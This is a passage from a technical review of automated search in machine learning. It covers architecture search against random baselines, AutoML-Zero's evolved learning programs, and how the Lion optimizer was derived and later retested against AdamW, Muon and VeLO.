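| Random search, early stopping | random | 9 | 2.2 | 3.03% |
| Random search, weight sharing | random | 9.7 | 4.3 | 2.85% |

The first two rows predate cutout, a training trick that blanks out a square of each image. Cutout lowered the small NASNet's error from 3.41% to 2.65%, more than most of the differences between the other rows. The searched networks do stand out for their small size. Several come close to the best human designs with about an eighth of the weights.

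Luck also affects results more than a single published figure suggests. When Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with weight sharing, its perplexity on Penn Treebank rose from 55.5 to 56.5, and its average error over six runs on CIFAR-10 was 2.92%. In their rerun of DARTS, the network that ranked first of four after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600. None of the 12 architecture-search papers they checked from leading conferences came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

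*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, a paper from Huawei, compared each search method with the average random network from the method's own search space, an easier baseline than the best of many random networks, which Li and Talwalkar had used. For each of eight methods on each of five image datasets, it ran eight searches, drew eight networks at random and trained them all in the same way. The searched networks were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and only PDARTS did better than random on all five datasets. Most of the methods' settings had been tuned on CIFAR-10, and results were more erratic on the other datasets. ENAS, for instance, matched random sampling on CIFAR-10 but was 3.4% below it on CIFAR-100, which has more categories.

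The Huawei team then trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The worst network made over 50% more errors than the best, so a search had room to improve on random choice. But the average random network had an error rate of 2.97%, and DARTS's 2.76% is only about 7% lower.

### Who did the designing?

Although these spaces are large, random networks do well in them because people had finished most of the design work before the search began. NASNet's controller can choose from around 10^36 pairs of cells, far more than the 10^24 or so eight-statement optimizers in the Lion project's space. Yet a random cell usually makes a decent classifier, while none of two million random optimizers was as good as AdamW. Random cells do better because Zoph and colleagues had filled their space with operations that already worked and had fixed how the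 cells were stacked.

The Huawei team tested which of these human choices mattered most. When they replaced the DARTS operations with a deliberately clumsy set, including very large filters, and drew 56 random networks from the new space, accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points. The number of cells, which people choose, made a much larger difference, so the search was working on the part of the design that affected accuracy least.

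Even so, I think architecture search is useful when the search space is good and the search takes little compute. An engineer who needs a classifier for a particular phone can spend a few GPU-days to get a network that is slightly more accurate or much faster, and doesn't care who deserves the credit. EfficientNet-B0 is a good example, since its search weighed accuracy against computation, which is tedious to do by hand. But this makes architecture search useful as a tool for tuning, while the early claims were about replacing the designer. Evidence for those claims would have to come from sparse spaces, where random candidates fail, and AutoML-Zero is the main attempt to provide it.

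### Transformers

During this argument, the field moved to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It alternates attention layers, in which each word's representation draws on those of other words, with feed-forward layers that process each word separately. In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google looked for a better version using an evolutionary search, seeding the population with the original transformer. They called the result the Evolved Transformer.

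Narang, Fedus and colleagues tested the Evolved Transformer alongside dozens of human proposals in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt each modification in one codebase, kept the size or the computation roughly equal, and tried the networks on language-model training, three follow-up tasks and English–German translation. Most modifications gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, networks with more weights or more computation, or ideas that had originated in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer was among the architectures that generally did poorly.

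Narang and colleagues left the hyperparameters fixed, which favours the layout they were first chosen for. They did so because they thought a real improvement should survive without retuning, though they conceded that this might be too idealistic. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who answered confirmed that it was correct. Most of the human ideas failed too, so the result doesn't count against search in particular. But it does mean that an improvement in the setting where the search took place was weak evidence of an improvement elsewhere.

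*Primer* (2021) describes a later search for better transformers. Most of its gains came from two changes. One adds a small convolution inside the attention layers. The other, which helped more, changes the activation function, which a network applies to each number between one set of weights and the next. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and Primer then squares the positive ones. In the paper's own experiments, squared ReLU also beat SwiGLU, a more elaborate human design that is now common.

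*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Narang's exercise with newer modifications and larger models. At 1.2 billion weights, the model with squared ReLU averaged 48.8% on 12 tests, against 48.3% for a baseline with SwiGLU. This gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of modifications tested. Only two modifications, both human designs, passed that stricter standard, and one of them did not train stably at 3 billion weights. Squared ReLU therefore looks about as good as the best human alternative and is simpler, which is a respectable result for a search.

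### Making trained models cheaper to run

Language models can now propose new architectures, as in the ASI-Arch project, but much of the recent conventional architecture search has the more modest goal of finding a version of a working language model that needs less compute to run. NVIDIA's Puzzle (2024) combines search with distillation, in which a more efficient network learns to imitate the outputs of a trained one. Jet-Nemotron (Yuxian Gu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a trained model.

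*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes such a search at full scale. NVIDIA wanted to shrink a model with 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active at a time, to run in 24 gigabytes of memory. The engineers first worked out how many weights would fit, given the numerical precision and the expected workload. A small component called the router then learned which parts of the large model to keep. The engineers trained the router with two penalties, one for missing the size target and one for imitating the large model badly, and trained the remaining weights with only the second. The result has 74 billion weights, 9 billion of them active. As in DARTS, gradient descent chooses the layout, but here it starts from a model that people designed and had already trained at great expense.

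Other projects search for small models directly. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports a mixture, found by search, of attention and layers that need less computation. It beat every baseline of 500 million weights by at least 1.21% in accuracy on reasoning tests and 0.74 in perplexity. *LLMForge* (2026) searches for language models suited to the hardware of small devices. The economic case for such searches is strong because a company pays for a search once and saves on every query. NVIDIA's use of search in its own models also counts as adoption, though adoption by outsiders would be better evidence.

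Companies reveal little about the architectures of their strongest closed models, so any account of where today's designs came from has to rely on open models. People designed nearly all the main parts of those models: attention, the shortcut connections that carry information past each layer, the usual forms of normalization, SwiGLU, and mixtures of experts, which activate only some of the weights for each word. Search has contributed smaller pieces. Swish, the activation function in SwiGLU, got its name and much of its popularity from an automated search that Prajit Ramachandran and colleagues ran in 2017, although people had already proposed the same function under another name. The case for crediting search is stronger for squared ReLU, which NVIDIA has used in several Nemotron models.

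## AutoML-Zero, the search for whole learning algorithms from basic arithmetic

Architecture search relied on layers and training methods that people had designed. In 2020, Esteban Real and three co-workers at Google removed nearly all of these human-designed parts. Their system, AutoML-Zero, has to build both the model and its training rule from operations such as addition, multiplication and cosine. It was far from obvious that this could work, because almost every program built from these operations is useless.

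### What a candidate program looks like

Each program uses a small memory of numbered slots of three types: scalars (single numbers), vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers). An instruction names an operation, the slots it reads and the slot it writes. For example, "s4 = s0 − s1" subtracts scalar 1 from scalar 0 and stores the result in scalar 4. In the main experiments, a program had 25 slots and at most 87 instructions.

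The evaluator sets every slot to zero and runs Setup once. For each training example, it writes the input into vector 0, runs Predict, and takes the value in scalar 1 as the prediction. It then writes the correct answer into scalar 0 and runs Learn. After training, it runs only Predict on held-out examples to get the score. No slot is reserved for weights or a learning rate, so a weight is just a number that Learn changes and Predict uses.

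Real and colleagues chose the 65 operations to match what a student might learn in school before calculus. The list covers arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials, vectors and matrices, and some statistics. It has no derivatives, so a program that trains by gradient descent has to compute the gradient from these operations. Some of the matrix operations are more advanced than "high-school level" suggests, and they make the search much easier. A single instruction can multiply a matrix by a vector, which is most of what a neural network layer does. With scalar arithmetic alone, even a layer with eight inputs and eight outputs would need 64 multiplications.

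### How rare good programs are

The team measured a task's difficulty by the density of good programs, meaning the fraction of randomly generated programs that beat a hand-designed reference. In linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of the inputs, about one program in 10^7 beat a linear model trained by gradient descent. In other tasks nearly as trivial, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12. These figures overstate how common good programs are in the full search space, because the researchers allowed only the operations that a solution needs and fixed each routine at the right length.

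Testing 10^12 programs takes 10^8 seconds at the software's top speed of 10,000 programs per second on one core, so one success requires about 3.2 core-years. A thousand cores could do that in 28 hours, but the computing time grows tenfold each time good programs become ten times rarer. Random search found no solutions when the labels depended nonlinearly on the inputs.

Evolution was only 5 times as efficient as random search on linear regression, but its advantage grew quickly as tasks got harder. In a July 2020 blog post, Real and colleagues reported an advantage of up to tens of thousands of times. A 30,000-fold advantage would cut 3.2 core-years to about one core-hour.

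A simplified example shows where evolution's advantage over random search comes from. Suppose a program needs four particular instructions, and a random draw gets each one right one time in a thousand. Random search needs about 10^12 draws to get all four at once. If each correct instruction raised the score by itself, evolution could collect them one at a time in about 4,000 draws. The measured advantage is much smaller, probably because many steps towards a good program don't improve the score. Still, it is far larger than in architecture search, where random choice often came close to the best methods.

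### Reinventing backpropagation

To give evolution a nonlinear problem with a known solution, the team generated labels with "teachers", small neural networks with random weights:

label = u · max(0, Mx)

Here x is a list of eight inputs, M is an 8 × 8 matrix of weights and u is a list of eight more weights. With only one teacher, the best program contained that teacher's weights as constants. With 100 teachers, no fixed set of weights would work for all of them, so the search had to find a program that learns.

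In the program it found, Setup fills a matrix M and a list w with small random numbers and sets a learning rate η. Predict computes the hidden values h = Mx, replaces the negative ones with zero to get r, and outputs p = w · r. Learn then receives the correct label y and does the following:

1. It makes a list g with a 1 for each positive hidden value and a 0 for each of the others. This is the slope of the ReLU function.
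2. It computes the error, e = y − p, and multiplies it by η.
3. It multiplies the result by g to get d, the change it will make to w.
4. It multiplies d by w, entry by entry, which measures how much each hidden value contributed to the error.
5. It multiplies every entry of that list by every entry of x and adds the resulting matrix to M.
6. It adds d to w.

This is exactly gradient descent by backpropagation for M, but an approximation for w. The exact change to w is ηe times r, which depends on how large each hidden value is, whereas the program uses ηe times g, which depends only on whether the value is positive. If ηe is 0.05 and two entries of r are 2 and 0, the exact changes are 0.1 and 0, and the program's are 0.05 and 0. The approximation never moves a weight in the wrong direction, and it needs eight instructions instead of the exact rule's nine.

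### Making the search fast enough

The main experiments lifted the restrictions on operations and program length and used real images. Each task was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as cats and trucks. To reduce computation, the team multiplied each image by a random matrix that shrank it from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. They used 36 of the 45 possible class pairs for the search and kept the other 9 for choosing among the best algorithms from different searches.

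Many mutations change a program's code without changing what it does. The software therefore trained each new program for 10 steps, tested it on 10 examples and turned the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matched one in its records, the software reused the old score. This equivalence checking made the search four times faster. A rising accuracy threshold, which stopped weak programs early, made it about five times faster again. Each core evolved its own small population and regularly swapped half of it for programs from all the other cores (migration). Half the cores worked on handwritten digits instead of CIFAR-10 images, to keep the programs varied.

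The team tested these additions on a simplified version of the problem with 1,000 cores, running 30 searches for each setting. Without any of them, or with migration alone, no search beat a plain neural network. The success rate rose to 13% after adding equivalence checking, 27% after also adding the digits, and 53% after also adding the threshold. With all four additions but only 100 cores, the rate was 10%, and with 10 cores it was zero.

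The 2020 paper reported that equivalence checking improved the final results, but it had not controlled for overfitting, as members of the same group acknowledged in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, 2023). They repeated the comparison on data that the search had never used, and equivalence checking still helped. They also mention that AutoML-Zero won a Humies award.

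Each of the 20 main searches ran on 10,000 cores for about five days, or roughly 137 core-years. The whole experiment took around 2,700 core-years.

### The results on images

The searches tended to discover linear models with fixed weights first, then a faulty form of gradient descent, then a corrected one, and then a series of refinements. In 13 of the 20 searches, the best program beat a two-layer neural network on the held-back pairs of classes.

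The researchers took the best program overall, retuned its constants for full-size images, and compared it with two human designs, each given the same compute budget for tuning.

| Accuracy at telling two classes apart | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
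| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the evolved program made about 10% fewer errors than the network, a difference much larger than the noise. It also outperformed the network on three datasets that the search had not used.

Unlike a conventional neural network, the evolved algorithm multiplies pairs of input values together and weights each product. It adds random noise u to the input x to get a = x + u, subtracts the same noise to get b = x − u, and outputs aᵀWb, where W is a matrix of weights. During training, it scales each gradient to length one before using it. For its final predictions, it uses the sum of all the versions of W from training. People usually average the versions instead, but dividing by a constant doesn't change which of the two classes it predicts.

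The program should use the summed weights only after training, but it receives no signal that training has ended. It therefore replaces W with the running sum at the end of Predict and restores the ordinary weights at the start of Learn. During training, the two routines alternate, so the swap has no effect. After training, Learn never runs again, so the summed weights stay in place.

The team removed each feature in turn and retuned the rest. Accuracy fell by 0.16 percentage points without the noise, 1.20 without the scaled gradients, 1.46 without the multiplied inputs and 4.11 without the summed weights. The last figure is more than twice the program's lead over the two-layer network on CIFAR-10. Averaging weights over training is a human idea from the early 1990s, and the two-layer network did not use it.

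This makes the result less impressive than the equal tuning budgets suggest. A two-layer network has few settings, so more tuning soon stops helping. Adding the four features to simpler programs improved them too, so a person who added weight averaging to the network might well have closed the gap. The program did beat the network, but it combined ideas people already had. Real and colleagues acknowledged this in their blog post, writing that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

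### Adapting to the task

The team also tested whether changing the task changes what evolution finds. To save computation, they warm-started these searches from the rediscovered neural network. They ran each condition 30 times and compared it with 30 control runs.

- With only 80 training examples, 8 of the 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known way to limit overfitting. None of the controls, which had 800 examples, did so.
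- With 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs developed a learning rate that shrinks during training. With 100 passes, only 3 did.
- With all ten CIFAR-10 classes instead of two, 24 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights. None of the two-class controls did. The researchers do not know why this helps.

In one run, the learning rate shrank because an instruction replaced it with its arctangent at every step. A rate of 0.37 becomes 0.354, then keeps shrinking. People get the same effect with a decay formula, and few would think to use the arctangent.

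These are some of the most convincing results in the project, because the controls rule out luck. They suggest that this kind of search could be useful for adapting a working method to unusual conditions. But here too, the first two adaptations match techniques people already used, and the starting network was already good.

### What the search could not do

Like convolution, batch normalization was a standard technique that AutoML-Zero could not discover. It rescales the numbers inside a network using averages over a group of examples, but AutoML-Zero's programs process one example at a time, so they cannot take such averages. The programs also have no loops or reusable functions, so a search for a deep network would have to discover every layer separately. Real and colleagues acknowledged that their choices still limited what the search could find.

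The evolved programs also needed a good deal of human work afterwards. Some computed an important setting from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks. One used the length of a vector as its learning rate. On full-size images that length was different, and accuracy could collapse. Someone had to read the code, find the instruction responsible and replace it with a tunable constant. The raw programs also contained many instructions that did nothing, and working out what the rest did took further experiments. A fully automatic system would have to do all this work itself.

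### What came after

One response was to keep the basic operations but search for a much smaller part. A month after AutoML-Zero appeared, Liu, Brock and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving Normalization-Activation Layers*, searched for a replacement for batch normalization and the activation function that usually follows it. They built candidates from operations such as additions, square roots and averages, and tested them in human-designed image classifiers. Good candidates were rare here as well. None of 5,000 random layers beat the standard combination of batch normalization and ReLU, and most did no better than guessing.

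Their best layer, EvoNorm-B0, clearly improved on the standard combination in most tests. Against a stronger alternative, batch normalization with Swish, it won four of eight comparisons on ImageNet and lost two, never by more than half a percentage point. It also did better at finding objects in photographs, scoring 44.0 against 43.1 in one setup. The team kept the training settings used for the older layers, which probably put EvoNorm-B0 at a disadvantage. With similar computation and the same rules for discarding bad candidates, random search found only a simplified version of the standard combination, so evolution accounts for some of the improvement. The improvement is real but modest, and it applies to one component of a human-designed network.

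In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) extended the approach from image classification to robot control. They evolved programs to control a simulated four-legged robot that can lose the use of a leg at any moment. Their best program earned a reward of 570 in training, against 360 for the best neural network, and was the only one that could cope with the loss of any leg. It has 608 adjustable numbers, compared with thousands in the networks. But it was the best result of 20 searches, and the team had designed the task. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart while the physics changes gradually, an LSTM did slightly better than the evolved programs.

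The most striking success came in numerical computing. Computers cannot calculate functions such as 2^x exactly, so they use approximations built from simple operations. Real, Rossini and colleagues (2023), in *AutoNumerics-Zero*, started from empty programs and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For x between 0 and 1, their search found this formula, in which the c's are constants:

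y = x + c₃/x

2^x ≈ (c₄ / (y + c₁/y + c₂) − c₅)⁸

The formula takes ten operations, because squaring three times gives the eighth power. The part in brackets approximates 2^(x/8), which is easier than approximating 2^x directly because 2^(x/8) is flatter. The formula is accurate to 14 significant figures, more than a million times better than earlier approximations of the same size, and the team proved a bound on its error. This was a tough comparison because mathematicians have worked on the exponential function for centuries. But for the error function, which is common in statistics, a standard human technique did better when high accuracy was needed.

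This shows that a search from basic operations can beat the best human work on a well-studied problem. But the problem was unusually suitable, because the evaluator could measure accuracy directly and with little compute, and because a good formula for 2^x, unlike a learning method, does not have to work on new kinds of data.

Searches from simple parts still mostly rediscover what people know. In *RL4RLA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a program assemble methods that use random sampling to solve large systems of equations. They arranged the problems in stages, so that at each stage the previous method fails but adding one new component solves the problem. The program recovered several leading human methods this way. But the researchers could lay out a path to those methods because they already knew them, and nobody can do that for a method that hasn't been invented. The researchers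 prefer simple operations because language models tend to follow common patterns in existing code, which is a reasonable concern, but their results don't settle it.

As of December 2026, no search from operations as basic as AutoML-Zero's appears to have set a record on a standard machine learning benchmark. EvoNorm-B0 came closest within machine learning, but it depended on human-designed networks for everything else. Lion, the best-known result from the same group, came from a search that started with an existing algorithm. Real and colleagues had expected more computing power to improve the results of searches from scratch, but most researchers turned to richer starting points.

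*RecRSI* (2026), a paper on discovering recommendation methods, puts AutoML-Zero at the start of a line of work that now relies mainly on language models to write the candidate programs. Systems that use language models hold the recent records. One of them, described in *MLEvolve* (2026), won medals in 65.3% of the tasks in MLE-Bench, a benchmark made from past data science competitions, and had the best overall result of the systems compared.

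## Searching for optimizers and the case of Lion

An optimizer is much smaller than the whole learning algorithms that AutoML-Zero searched for. It fits in about ten lines of code, and every large neural network needs one, so even a 10% saving in training time would be worth a lot of money. Lion, the best-known product of program search in machine learning, is an optimizer.

### What AdamW does

The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient g from each weight w:

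w ← w − η·g

Here η is the learning rate. This rule works badly when gradients are noisy, or when some weights have far larger gradients than others. AdamW deals with both problems by keeping two running averages for every weight. Leaving out two minor corrections, each step is:

m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

w ← w − η·(m/√v + λ·w)

The average m, called the momentum, smooths out noise. Dividing it by √v cancels the scale of the gradients, so a weight with gradients around 0.001 moves about as far as one with gradients around 10. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

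Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.01 at every step. Then m and √v both settle at 0.01, their ratio is 1, and the weight moves by η. If the gradient alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, √v is still 0.01 but m shrinks to about 0.0005, and the weight moves by a twentieth of η. AdamW therefore takes smaller steps when successive gradients have opposite signs.

Irwan Bello and colleagues, including Zoph and Le, made an early attempt to find better update rules automatically in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their controller, similar to the one that wrote network layouts, built formulas from the gradient, its running average and simple functions. One formula, PowerSign, multiplies the gradient by e (about 2.72) when it has the same sign as its running average, and divides it by e otherwise. Another, AddSign, doubles the gradient when the signs match and sets it to zero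 otherwise. Chen and colleagues later trained image classifiers with these two rules and got accuracy 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points lower than with AdamW. They attributed the weakness of such searches to tight limits on the formulas, which could not change how the running average is computed.

### The search

Each candidate program in the Lion project had only two memory slots, so it could not need more memory than AdamW, but it could use those slots in any way. The evolutionary search started from 1,000 programs based on AdamW and changed one statement at a time, with 45 functions to choose from.

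A single search ran on 100 of Google's TPU v2 chips for about three days and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The software detected faulty and duplicate programs before running them, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed training. Because results varied a lot between runs, the team ran five searches and then started another round from the best program found so far. The total was about 3,000 TPU-days, close to the number of GPU-days that the NASNet and AmoebaNet searches used.

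None of the two million random programs came close to AdamW. A stronger control kept AdamW's formula and used evolution to tune only its constants, with four times as much compute. The full search clearly beat this control too, so its gains on the proxy task came from new code, not just better tuning.

### Meta-overfitting

A gain on the proxy task may not carry over to other tasks. The optimizer's code can fit the quirks of the proxy task, just as a model's weights can overfit the quirks of its training examples. Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting, and they detected it by testing programs from successive stages of a search on a task about 500 times larger. In one search, results on the larger task began to fall after 15% of the run, while the proxy score kept rising. In another, the decline began at about 90%, and the best program was better than the first search's. Across 50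 searches, about half started to meta-overfit early, and those that did so late tended to find programs that worked better on larger tasks.

To check that programs found on the small proxy task also worked at larger scale, the team tested them in stages. Programs that did well on the proxy went on to a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one a hundred times larger. Few candidates reached the larger tests, which saved compute. The final choice therefore depended on these tests as well as on the evolutionary search. A later survey of optimizers, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), still recommends especially careful checks of discovered optimizers across model sizes, for the same reason.

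### From evolved code to Lion

With the useless statements removed, the core of the winning program was:

m = 0.101·g + 0.899·v

v ← −0.109·g + 1.109·m

w ← w − 0.0002·η·(m/√(m²) + 0.46·w)

It also capped the gradient and took its arcsine at the start of each step, and calculated a hyperbolic cosine near the end. The researchers then simplified it:

1. The hyperbolic cosine went into a slot that the next step overwrote before reading, so they deleted it.
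2. Removing the cap and the arcsine did not reduce quality, so they deleted those as well.
3. The square root of m² is the size of m without its sign. If m is −0.02, then m² is 0.0004, its root is 0.02, and the ratio is −1. So m/√(m²) is always +1 or −1, which is the sign function.
4. Substituting the formula for m into the formula for v gives −0.109g + 1.109 × (0.101g + 0.899v), or about 0.003g + 0.997v. This is an ordinary running average, so the program needs only one memory slot.

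Lion uses rounder numbers. With 0.9 and 1.1 in place of 0.899 and 1.109, the same substitution gives 0.01g + 0.99v. The rounding looks harmless, but it shortens the average's effective memory from about 330 steps to 100. After renaming v as m, the finished optimizer is:

w ← w − η·(sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g) + λ·w)

m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

Lion descends from AdamW, which divides the average gradient by the root of the average squared gradient. The evolved program instead divides the average by the root of its own square, which leaves only the sign. Apart from weight decay, every weight therefore moves by exactly the learning rate η at every step. These steps are larger than AdamW's, so Lion usually needs a learning rate about ten times smaller and a correspondingly stronger weight decay. Lion also stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two, which in one image-classification setup reduced the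 minimum number of chips from 16 to 8.

Optimizers had used the sign function since at least 1993. Lion's new feature is that it gives the current gradient a weight of 10% when computing a step but only 1% when updating its running average of past gradients. When Chen and colleagues used the same weight for both, accuracy fell below AdamW's. The invention is small, but a person could easily have missed it.

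### What the inventors reported

Lion did best on images. A vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW. The lead shrank to 0.65 percentage points when the training images had heavy random distortions, and to 0.1 on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. When training diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, Lion matched AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps at the highest resolution tested.

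The most striking claim was that Lion used up to five times less compute on JFT, a huge internal Google image collection. That figure compares a model trained with Lion to a larger model trained with AdamW that reached similar accuracy. When the models were the same size, Lion's accuracy on ImageNet was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points higher.

Lion also helped a large image-text model set a record of 88.3% on ImageNet without training on the benchmark's labelled examples, 2 points above the previous best. The same model had scored 85.7% with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW, so it would not have set the record without Lion.

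Most of the ImageNet experiments favoured Lion by using large batches, with each gradient averaged over 4,096 images. In the team's own test of batch sizes, Lion did best with 4,096 and AdamW with 256. Large batches are useful in practice because they let many chips work in parallel, but for someone free to choose the batch size, Lion's advantage would probably be smaller than in the headline figures.

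The results on text were weaker. On two fairly small datasets, Lion was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. On a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), models with up to 7.5 billion weights had the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor throughout training. The Lion models scored slightly higher on a set of language tasks, but Chen and colleagues concede that perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the data are plentiful and good, which would mean that Lion helps least in the most expensive training runs.

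### Independent tests on language models

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) trained two language models, BERT and T5, with Lion and AdamW, giving each optimizer the same 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single GPU. They let the learning rate decay fully in the time allowed. A model usually performs best only after its learning rate has fallen, so stopping the baseline halfway through its schedule makes a rival look faster by comparison. Lion matched AdamW's training loss in some of the BERT runs but never gave better results on later tasks, and on T5 it was clearly worse. The team tuned Lion's settings but ran into numerical instability. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a setup built around AdamW, though that would still be a problem for anyone hoping to swap one optimizer for the other.

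*Sophia* (2023) found that Lion and AdamW performed almost equally well on two sizes of GPT-2, an older language model. Its authors were introducing a rival optimizer, also called Sophia, so they had no reason to overstate Lion's performance.

| Test | Tested by | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy | Chen and colleagues | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| The same, with distorted images | Chen and colleagues | 80.1% | 80.8% |
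| GPT-2 small, loss (lower is better) | *Sophia* | 2.921 | 2.924 |
| GPT-2 medium, loss (lower is better) | *Sophia* | 2.691 | 2.678 |
| BERT after 24 hours, GLUE score | Kaddour and colleagues | 77.9 | 71.4 |
| BERT after 24 hours, SuperGLUE score | Kaddour and colleagues | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| T5 after 24 hours, instruction tasks | Kaddour and colleagues | 39.5 | 33.7 |

In the most careful comparison, by Wen and colleagues, Lion performed about as well as AdamW. They tuned each of eleven optimizers at several model sizes and amounts of data, adjusting one hyperparameter at a time until nothing improved. Lion's disadvantage grew as the models got larger. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite on their small text collections, where Lion's lead tended to grow with model size. The later result deserves more weight because the tuning was more thorough, though the models in that part of the study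 had at most 520 million parameters.

Human-designed optimizers also fared badly when retested. Sophia's inventors had reported it to be twice as fast as AdamW. Three of them, David Hall, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang, were also on Wen's team, which found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with under half a billion weights. They traced part of the original result to software that didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate look lower than it was.

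Lion has set a benchmark record and been used in Google's advertising system, and in retests on language models it roughly matched AdamW. None of these retests covered images, so the evidence for its larger gains there still comes mainly from its inventors' experiments.

### AlgoPerf and Muon

AlgoPerf, an open competition for training methods, measured how quickly each entry trained eight models to a target level of performance on identical hardware. One contest allowed five tuning attempts per model, and the other counted any tuning towards the training time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which had 18 submissions from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo won the contest that allowed tuning, and was about 28% faster than a well-tuned relative of AdamW. Schedule Free AdamW won the other, and was about 8% faster than its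 baseline. People designed both methods. Google researchers submitted several entries, mostly variations on Adam, but nobody entered Lion, although it was already public, so the competition did not measure it directly.

AdamW and Lion compute each weight's step from that weight's own gradients. Shampoo and its relatives instead treat a layer's weights as a matrix and multiply the gradient by other matrices, so each weight's step also depends on the gradients of other weights in the layer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space lacked the functions needed to build such methods, so their evolutionary search could not have found Shampoo however long it ran.

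Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the most successful optimizer of this kind. It keeps a momentum matrix M for each layer and repeatedly replaces it with:

M·(a + b·MᵀM + c·(MᵀM)²)

A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. Each round leaves the directions unchanged and turns a stretch of s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. The designers chose a, b and c so that five rounds bring all the amounts close to 1.

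A small example shows how Muon differs from Lion. Suppose M has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), so it stretches inputs by 4 in one direction and by 2 in another. Muon turns M into roughly the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which stretches by 1 in both directions. Lion takes the sign of each entry, which gives a matrix of four ones. That matrix stretches by 2 in the first direction and by 0 in the second, so the weaker direction disappears from the update.

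Muon's speed advantage depends on the setting. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, a speedup of 1.11 to 1.18 times. Wen and colleagues found that the best speedups from the matrix methods fell from 1.4 times on their smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights, where Muon no longer improved results on downstream tasks. Extrapolating, they predicted that AdamW would be slightly ahead at 7 billion weights with a standard amount of data. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two refinements of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with their own results to that benchmark's smaller batches, whose noisier gradients favour methods that average more.

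Muon has done better on larger models than that extrapolation suggested. NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon and SOAP, another matrix method, consistently beat AdamW on models with billions of weights trained on trillions of tokens. Muon's advantage is less certain after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In one experiment from *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Muon learned earlier than a tuned AdamW, but the two were nearly equal over the whole run.

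Muon is also more widely used than Lion. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 language models with the highest scores on a widely used index. Every optimizer that the developers had disclosed was a version of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Many developers don't disclose their optimizer, so some may use Lion. But the main successor to AdamW so far for training large language models is Muon, which people designed.

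### VeLO, a neural network as an optimizer

Google researchers had also tried replacing the optimizer's formula with a neural network, in *VeLO* (2022). For each layer of the model being trained, a recurrent network reads statistics such as momentum, the recent loss and the fraction of training completed, then sets up a tiny network that computes the change to each weight. The researchers trained VeLO on thousands of small learning tasks by changing its own weights at random in opposite directions, comparing the resulting losses, and moving the weights in the direction that gave the lower loss.

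Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or around 120,000 TPU-days, about 40 times Lion's total if one ignores differences between chips. Its creators hoped that doing this once would speed up everyone's training from then on. In their tests, untuned VeLO was on average more than seven times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. They noted that ordinary optimizers tuned over thousands of trials could still do better on average.

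*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested these claims on four tasks from the AlgoPerf benchmark. VeLO takes the planned number of training steps as an input, and this number turned out to need tuning. With the full number, VeLO missed the training target on one task and reached it on another, and with 75% of that number the two results were reversed. VeLO also reduced training loss slowly, scoring 0.19 on a speed scale from 0 to 1, while Adam with default settings scored 1.00.

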